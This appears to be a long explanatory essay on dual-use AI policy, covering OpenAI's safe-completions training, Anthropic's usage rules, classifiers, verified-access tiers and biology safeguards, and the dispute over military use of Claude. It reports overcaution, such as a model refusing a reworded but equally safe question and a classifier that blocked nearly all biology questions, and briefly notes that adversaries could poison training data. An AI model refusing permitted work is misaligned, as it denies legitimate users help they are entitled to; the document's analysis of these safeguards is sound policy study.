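*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), classifies requests mainly by the user's apparent intent. A request is benign if it is clearly harmless, malicious if the user states or strongly implies a harmful aim, and dual-use if the intent is unclear. One of the paper's examples is a question about regaining access to an account, which is dual-use because the account may belong to somebody else. A request can therefore change category when the user adds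 a sentence of explanation, even though the information requested is the same.

Security specialists are used to dual-use tools. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that technicians use remote-desktop software to fix customers' computers, while intruders use it to keep their foothold in a network. But a chatbot has to respond within seconds, often to someone it knows almost nothing about, whereas a committee that reviews dual-use research can spend weeks on a named scientist's proposal.

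### Categories for cybersecurity and biology

Anthropic added a section on attacks against computers and networks to its *Usage Policy* in a change that took effect in September 2025. The current version prohibits using Claude to find or exploit flaws in a system "without authorization of the system owner", but allows the same work with the owner's permission.

Permission is a more practical test than Forge's distinction between good and bad purposes, because a contract can prove that permission was given. The test also covers "grey hat" hackers, who, as Lent and colleagues explain, enter other people's systems uninvited to make them more secure. The policy forbids such uninvited access even if the hackers mean well.

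A model usually can't check the contract, though, so Anthropic also uses classifiers that sort requests by the kind of work. An earlier version of Anthropic's cyber rules for its Opus and Sonnet models blocked two categories. "Prohibited use" covered work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. "High risk dual use" covered work that defenders also do, such as exploiting flaws and building attack tools. Vetted users could apply to have this second block lifted.

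Biology has a similar middle category. In August 2026, Anthropic listed virology, toxicology and molecular design among the subjects it considers dual-use. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) gives two examples of why these subjects are hard to divide: developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom.

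| Anthropic's treatment | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Open to all users | Reviewing code, fixing known flaws, sorting security alerts | Understanding symptoms and lab results, learning biology |
| Dual-use, with fuller help for vetted users | Exploiting flaws and building attack tools for authorised tests | Virology, toxicology, molecular design |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, extortion, mass destruction of data | Developing biological weapons, or making an agent deadlier or harder to treat |

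The biology prohibitions resemble the list that the US biosecurity board drew up for dual-use research. Anthropic prohibits using Claude to modify a biological agent "to adjust or optimize" its lethality, its ability to spread or its resistance to medical countermeasures, among other properties. Read literally, this would forbid weakening a virus to make a vaccine, since that also adjusts its lethality. The rule comes under a heading about weapons, so Anthropic presumably doesn't mean it that way, but a classifier needs more exact instructions than a human reader.

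### Judging the answer instead of the user

OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer in full or refuse. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with two versions of a technical question about fireworks. Both asked for the same information, but OpenAI's o3 model answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded more suspicious. The model's decision depended on the apparent intent, although the danger lay in the information.

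In August 2025, OpenAI described a different method, "safe completions", which it had used to train GPT-5. The model learns to choose between three kinds of response. It answers harmless questions directly. When a detailed answer would be dangerous but a general one would not, it gives the general one. If even partial help would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

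OpenAI draws the line at "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step instructions and help with fixing a failed attempt both count. A model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work, but may not coach someone through stealing a car. This test resembles the idea of added risk used to answer the kitchen-knife objection, but OpenAI applies it to each answer instead of to the whole model.

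During reinforcement learning, one grading model scores each answer for safety (*s*) and another scores it for helpfulness (*h*), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

reward = *h* × *s*

In these invented examples, each score is helpfulness multiplied by safety. Detailed instructions for a weapon might be perfectly helpful but completely unsafe, so they would score 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A general explanation that refers the user to a qualified professional might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The training therefore favours the general explanation.

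The formula also lets a model trade a little safety for more helpfulness. An answer with slightly too much detail might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, for a reward of 0.72, which would be higher than the fully safe answer's 0.6. Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as strict adherence to the safety policy, but the formula achieves this only if the safety grader penalizes small violations heavily enough.

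OpenAI still gives intent some weight. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it would give to anyone else.

### What OpenAI's comparison found

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in their safety training. The other pair was two released models, o3, trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, trained to give safe completions. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model then graded every answer as safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

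GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe completions also improved safety on dual-use prompts, while safety on other prompts stayed about the same. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones.

For a further random selection of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five human reviewers compared each pair of answers without knowing which model had written which or seeing OpenAI's policy.

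| Human reviewers' judgement | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answer is safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: answer is the more helpful one | 30% | 53% |
| Released models: answer is safe | 85% | 90% |
| Released models: answer is the more helpful one | 32% | 56% |

The controlled pair is better evidence for the method than the comparison between GPT-5 Thinking and o3, because those two models also differ in design, training data and general ability. The controlled pair shows modest gains in safety. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two controlled models were equally safe, and safe completions raised helpfulness by about half a point.

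It may still have made the unsafe answers less dangerous. The graders rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe biology answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. The controlled models differed in the same direction.

The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive, because the scale partly guarantees it. A bare refusal scores 1 by definition, while a refusal with some safety advice scores at least 2. The human reviewers could tell whether an answer looked dangerous, but OpenAI chose them for their record on general office work, so few would know whether a particular detail would help someone grow a virus.

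*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of similar work by other researchers on explanations and safer alternatives, though its own method keeps the refusal and is designed to make it more constructive.

Safe completions don't solve the problem of the two people who want code to break into a server. If the model can't tell the owner from the thief, it gives both general advice. This rightly keeps the code from the thief, but the owner still can't test the repair.

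### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic gives some users more access than others. On 9 November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to the public and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want to use Mythos for security work or biomedical research have to apply.

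The arrangement began in June with earlier versions, shortly before the Commerce Department's directive interrupted access to both. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had until then considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class and had let only a handful of organisations use one. The Hacker News (2026) called the split unusual because it was based on safety classifiers rather than capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions calls them "two configurations" of one model and describes biology and cybersecurity as "high-risk, dual-use domains". Biden's executive order would have put both configurations in the same category, because its definition applied regardless of safeguards.

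When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the user usually gets an answer from a weaker model instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. This limits how much help the user gets without necessarily refusing the request.

The safeguards reduce performance only slightly for most work. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable and 75.3 for Mythos, and attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene. But these scores average many kinds of science, and a virologist would notice the safeguards far more often than a physicist. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic lists only Mythos's scores, so readers can't see how much the public version loses in the fields the safeguards are for.

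### Who is asking

Security teams apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits and attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
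| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

An individual must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a testing accreditation, and must confirm that it carries out background checks and controls the devices its staff use. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and any request with a stated malicious purpose remain off limits in every tier.

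With these tiers, the answer depends largely on who the user is. If the server's owner has the right tier, Mythos can write the code. The thief who sends Fable the same request will probably get a response from a weaker model, which may also block it. This resembles export licensing, except that a company makes the decision.

The user's identity matters even more for a model like the protein model in the test cases. A user might give it a target shape and ask for a protein that fits, with no explanation. These requests are all molecular design, so a classifier that treated molecular design as dual-use would flag every one. The developer would have to rely mainly on knowing its customers.

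A professional position doesn't prove good intentions. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose work with Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. Work that "could support" a weapon is dual-use, so the cases don't establish that anyone was building one. They do show why Anthropic wants to keep monitoring users after giving them access. Everyone in the cyber programme must let the company retain data for monitoring, unless their organisation has an exemption.

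### Researchers who get blocked

These safeguards mostly affect legitimate users because there are so many more of them. Suppose one biology question in 100,000 comes from someone planning harm, and a classifier flags 99 per cent of those questions and 1 per cent of the others. In a million questions, it would flag about 10 harmful ones and 10,000 harmless ones.

Constantin reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and accepted many false alarms. The company had a serious reason to be careful, because its tests had found that the model could give "significant uplift" to someone trying to make biological weapons. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. That is a large improvement for patients and students if the classifier still catches dangerous requests,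 but the 85 per cent figure doesn't show whether it does. Virologists and toxicologists gained much less, because their subjects stayed in the dual-use category.

People who qualify can gain access by applying. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked while using Claude and then getting approval for "Dual-use cybersecurity activities" a few days after applying. A delay of that length is tolerable for planned work but could be serious in an emergency. Attackers exploited more than half of widely abused flaws within a day of their disclosure, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 cited by Lent and colleagues. A sensible security team would therefore apply before it needs access.

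A small testing company without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. These requirements are a reasonable way to exclude criminals who have just set up a company, but they also exclude honest specialists whose companies are new, at least from Red Team Access.

### A private company as gatekeeper

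Anthropic writes the criteria, judges the applications and can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in some of these decisions. Its own product Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.2. Other firms need separate approval for each customer service they want to build with the programme's models, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. That restriction has a good safety reason, since Anthropic hasn't vetted those customers. But these rules also let Anthropic decide what some of its competitors may sell, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is acting out of caution or self-interest.

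Anthropic's discretion is somewhat limited because it relies on accreditations from other bodies and because the US government takes part in the highest tier, though a European firm that tests power grids may not want a foreign government to review its application. Gounder objects that no law backs the system. Anthropic blocked the five groups of scientists voluntarily, and no legal safeguard would have stopped them if it hadn't. A competitor with looser standards could serve the same customers. Public rules on who qualifies would address both complaints, since they would bind every company and give rejected applicants a basis for appeal.

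### No equivalent for open weights

Vetted access depends on accounts, monitoring and the ability to revoke access, so it works only while the developer runs the model. The developer of the general model could set up a programme like Anthropic's, but the image model's weights are open, so its developer could not do the same.

Safe completions transfer slightly better than a separate classifier because training puts the behaviour into the model's weights, where it lasts until someone removes it by fine-tuning. The classifier runs on the developer's computers, so a new user's copy of the model has no classifier unless that user chooses to run one.

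The value of restricting a closed model therefore depends partly on what open models can do. For simple tasks that an open model can also do, such as the flaw-finding that alarmed officials in June, blocking a request to Fable mostly inconveniences people who would rather use Fable. The safeguards matter more for the hardest tasks, and only until an open model can do those too.

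## Military use of civilian models, and the charge that the broad sense hides it

Developers' rules on dual-use requests deal mainly with criminals, terrorists and careless scientists. But armies and intelligence agencies also use commercial models, often with the developer's agreement, and some critics think policymakers have paid too little attention to this because they were preoccupied with misuse. The fullest version of the criticism comes from Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and Meredith Whittaker leads the messaging service Signal. They use "dual use" in the narrow sense, and their argument has four steps:

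1. Policy on dual-use models concentrates on the hypothetical danger that a model will help someone make CBRN weapons.
2. Commercial models already serve intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, which armies abbreviate to ISTAR.
3. Personal data in the models' training material feeds these uses.
4. Rules designed around CBRN weapons therefore miss the military harm for which there is the best evidence.

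### What the rules leave out

The main evidence that policy concentrates on CBRN weapons was Biden's 2023 executive order. Khlaaf and colleagues argued that its compute thresholds effectively exempted current military uses from reporting, since almost no model in 2024 had used 10^26 operations. They also thought compute was a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below 10^26 supports this view.

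American policy has since moved away from CBRN weapons, and Trump's order of June 2026 covers only cyber capabilities. But that order, Biden's order and the EU's code of practice all omit military targeting from the dangers they list. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful military operations by the federal government. The claim that the rules leave out targeting therefore holds up better now than the claim that they concentrate on CBRN weapons.

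The broad sense of "dual-use" is less clearly to blame. Boulanin and colleagues use the broad sense and still count the military use of DJI's drones as misuse, because DJI opposes it. The rules leave out military harm mostly because legislators added severity thresholds and lists of dangers that don't mention it. But the broad sense can miss harm from military use that a model's maker intended. If a company sells an army a model for finding targets, the army is using it as intended, however many civilians die as a result.

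### Commercial models in intelligence and targeting

Much of the 2024 evidence for military use came from sales pitches. Microsoft had proposed that images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield. Primer Technologies advertised software that writes targeting reports from public sources, and Scale AI offered US Special Operations Command an "AI ammo-factory". These pitches show that the companies wanted military customers, but not that any military bought the products or that the products worked.

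Khlaaf and colleagues' most serious examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which the Israeli military used in Gaza and which, by their account, facilitated a large number of civilian deaths. They acknowledge that none of the three is a foundation model and present them as a precedent. This precedent suggests that an army will act on error-prone predictions about individuals, but it can't establish how often armies use foundation models in this way.

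Better evidence came out of a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed as undisputed that American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems.

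Commercial models serve military intelligence, as Khlaaf and colleagues said. The evidence that foundation models have caused civilian deaths is much thinner, and none of these sources connects a foundation model to a particular mistaken strike. The headline of Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* suggests wartime use, but "advanced AI tools" need not be foundation models. Secrecy may account for some of the gap, since armies classify their operations and companies guard their technology. The lack of public evidence is therefore little reassurance that foundation models haven't caused civilian deaths.

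### Does the training data matter?

Developers train models on text and pictures from the web, and sometimes on information from data brokers, firms that sell personal data. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that an attacker can recover some of this material just by questioning the trained model. Attempts to make a model "unlearn" a person's record can even make the record easier to reconstruct. A US order restricts the sale of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern", but not the sale of models trained on such data.

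This is the weakest step in the argument, because the examples mostly involve data that the model receives after training. In one example, someone connected smart glasses to a face-recognition service. The service found web pages about a stranger, and a foundation model read them and worked out the stranger's name and job. Primer's software similarly takes in public sources as they appear. In both cases the model is useful because it can combine information, and it could still do so if its developer had removed every name from the training data. Removing the names would make it harder to extract private facts from a model, but would do little to hinder an army that has its own database of phone records.

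### Separate models for armies

Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military systems and personal data from commercial foundation models, partly for the military's own security. An enemy can plant misleading examples on web pages that developers use for training, or bribe one of the many people who rate a model's answers. Military engineers normally document where every component of a system came from, but nobody can do that for a model trained on much of the internet. The US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

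They want governments to require that kind of documentation, limit the flow of personal data, and extend those limits to models trained on it. They also want governments to assess whether armies can build their own models without commercial ones. They concede that an army's own model would still make mistakes and could leak its training data through its answers.

Cost is another obstacle. An army that wanted its own equivalent of the general model would need thousands of leading chips for months and, if it avoided the public web, trillions of tokens of text from other sources. Governments have so far settled for partial separation. Claude Gov was a dedicated product, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. If these are commercial models with extra training, as the phrase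 suggests, they keep whatever errors or sabotage the original training introduced. Full separation would make it easier for other states to tell military systems from civilian ones, but governments would have to choose it, and the army that downloaded the image model would have no reason to.

### Rare disasters and lawful wars

One reply to Khlaaf and colleagues is that legislators are right to start with mass-casualty weapons, because a successful attack could kill far more people than a targeting error. Suppose that mistakes by military AI kill 500 civilians a year, and that a biological attack made possible by a model would kill 100,000. The two dangers are equal, on average, if the yearly chance of the attack is:

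500 ÷ 100,000 = 0.005, or once in 200 years

If the chance is higher, the attack is the bigger problem. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure such a small probability well, so choosing priorities depends heavily on judgement.

The evidence for this kind of misuse has grown since 2024. Anthropic's test results for Fable 5 and the five groups of scientists it blocked make "hypothetical" a less fitting description, although neither amounts to an attack. The evidence on CBRN weapons is mostly about what models could do, whereas for military intelligence there is proof of use but little public information about the consequences.

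Another reply is that states have a right to defend themselves and armies have always used civilian technology. A soldier who uses the image model to recognise an enemy tank isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, also governs military use. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants whatever software they use. The EU cited international law as a reason for leaving military systems out of the AI Act.

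This reply only partly succeeds. Humanitarian law binds the parties to a conflict, but it doesn't specify how a software company should test a model before selling it to them, and it doesn't govern peacetime surveillance of a country's own residents. An army can hardly know whether it is obeying the law if it doesn't know how often its software is wrong. Khlaaf and colleagues cite an argument that Israel's reliance on inexact data could itself breach humanitarian law.

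### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, discuss acceptable error. They start from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr separated the experts' job of calculating how large a risk is from society's job of deciding, through its elected institutions, how much risk to tolerate. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people.

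Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have taken over the second job as well as the first. They call the result "safety revisionism", in which companies borrow terms from safety engineering and weaken their meaning. For example, a safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. AI companies apply the term to much vaguer claims, such as that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe".

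A common numerical scale in other engineering fields, the safety integrity level, rates a protective system by how often it fails when needed. Khlaaf and West give the percentages, and the last column applies them to 10,000 occasions.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Expected failures in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10 to 100 |
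| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 to 10 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.1 to 1 |

If the army's version of the image model mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one 2 per cent of the time, it would make 200 mistakes in 10,000, which would put it in the weakest band. The comparison is rough, because the scale was designed for equipment such as emergency shut-off valves. But anyone using it would at least have to decide whether 200 mistakes are acceptable.

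General tests of ability can't show whether a model is fit for a particular military use. A high score on puzzles doesn't establish that a model can pick out targets. Khlaaf and West contrast such tests with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design for particular conditions rather than "vehicles" in general. They criticise Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate foundation models, for relying on broad capability tests. The task force's work ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

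The criticism is convincing for military use, where the user and the task are known, but less so for misuse testing. An engineer can write a safety case for a targeting system, but not for every plan a future criminal might think of, so developers have to test for dangerous abilities in general. Khlaaf and West also reject human performance as a benchmark, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to rely on average performance alone, but a commander choosing between a model and a tired analyst will still want to know which makes fewer mistakes.

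Their complaint that nobody has publicly decided how much risk is acceptable is now out of date for some kinds of misuse, since California and New York have written casualty thresholds into law. For military use, one company and one government department tried to settle the question largely in private.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department had accepted limits on Claude for some time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, then signed an agreement with the company in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. The terms always barred mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning the use of lethal force by systems that act on their own.

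Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The monitoring software scored the risk of each request, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The deployment therefore had no real equivalent of the access tiers and blocking classifiers that Anthropic uses for other customers.

In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all the restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, Amodei wrote that AI enables things that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

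On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, called Anthropic's worries "understandable", and gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products.

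The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, explains that a supply-chain-risk designation lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of risks such as spying or sabotage. Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. That period ended in early September, but Vincent reported on 11 September that classified work would move off Claude by October, so the removal seems to have taken longer than planned.

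The government used two different laws, which is why two courts could disagree. In California, Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under a defence procurement statute was illegal. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had not given it a fair chance to respond. Their only written justification was a four-page memorandum. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic had no back door into models already in use, and that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company.

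Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) challenged the other designation, made under a law on the security of government purchasing, before the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the department. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that officials reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions that the department considered authorised and necessary.

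The two rulings conflict less on the facts than they seem to. A company with no access to a deployed model still decides how to train the next one, so Katsas's fear doesn't depend on a back door. But every supplier of AI models has that power. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that armies can't trace how a commercial model came to behave as it does, and this applies just as much to models from the companies replacing Anthropic.

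Supporters of the department object to a supplier having control over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, criticizes the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said publicly that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Their concern about control is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Anthropic accepts the department may do, but a weaker reason to call the company a security risk, since the two bans were in the contract from the beginning and Anthropic couldn't enforce them remotely.

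The cost to Anthropic is uncertain. It told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. An April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), notes that Amodei expected the "vast majority" of customers to be unaffected and that the company may have gained from the publicity.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open in November. Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep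 AI labs in line* that Michael has ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon and considers export controls, like those the government imposed in June, a suitable way to deal with uncooperative companies.

### A use the government wants and the maker forbids

Boulanin and colleagues define misuse as deliberately using a technology in a way that its creators did not intend and "would find undesirable or harmful". By that definition, the department would be misusing Claude if it used the model to control an autonomous weapon, even if the weapon was lawful and the president had ordered its use. An export official would consider the same use an ordinary military application.

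The broad sense therefore covers some military uses, but only because Anthropic's terms prohibit them. If the department puts a rival's model in the same weapon, and the rival has agreed to "all lawful uses", that use is within the maker's intended purposes. A regulator who relied on the broad sense would have a reason to examine only the weapon with Anthropic's model, even though both could be equally dangerous to the people on the ground.

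The two bans also leave out much of what worries Khlaaf and colleagues. The ban on mass surveillance protects Americans but not foreigners. The ban on autonomous warfare doesn't clearly rule out software that recommends targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer approves nearly all of them.

Limiting use to what is "lawful" is not a complete safeguard either. Khlaaf and colleagues note that American agencies can buy information from data brokers that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. A model that could search all of it at once might make mass surveillance possible without anyone breaking the law, which was also Amodei's concern. The judge who temporarily blocked the designation in March called the matter a public policy question that was "not for this Court to answer", in a passage reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Khlaaf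 and West would presumably want legislators to answer it.

### International talks on either side of the line

Governments have divided their international discussions of AI in much the same way. Civilian AI falls under the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024. The compact led to a new UN scientific panel on AI, whose mandate covers only non-military matters. Governments discuss military AI in talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, and at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

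Boulanin and colleagues find that the conversion of civilian AI into weapons gets little attention in either the civilian or the military talks. Negotiators largely kept it out of the compact because military uses were beyond the compact's scope. The talks on autonomous weapons and the REAIM summits have concentrated on AI developed in the military domain. A diplomat who wanted to discuss the image model would therefore have trouble finding a forum. The army's use of it is off the agenda in the civilian talks, and delegates to the military talks can discuss the finished targeting system but have paid little attention to the company that put the weights online.

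The division has some advantages. Governments that would never let a large UN forum examine their weapons may still agree there on civilian matters, and specialists in the law of war can concentrate on what they know. But civilian developers get little guidance from either side. Smaller companies told Boulanin and colleagues that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority and that they felt much less able than large AI companies to deal with them.

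Boulanin and colleagues recommend that international organisations coordinate their work across these divisions, that governments pay for independent testing, and that developers look for harmful uses before release. The last measure depends on developers wanting to prevent military use, and DJI's experience in Ukraine suggests that even then it may not be enough. It helps less when the developer welcomes the army as a customer. The dispute over Claude doesn't fit the forums well either. The talks on autonomous weapons could cover one of Anthropic's two bans, but the surveillance of a country's own citizens is outside their subject. The civilian forums would have to avoid that surveillance whenever a military agency conducts it.
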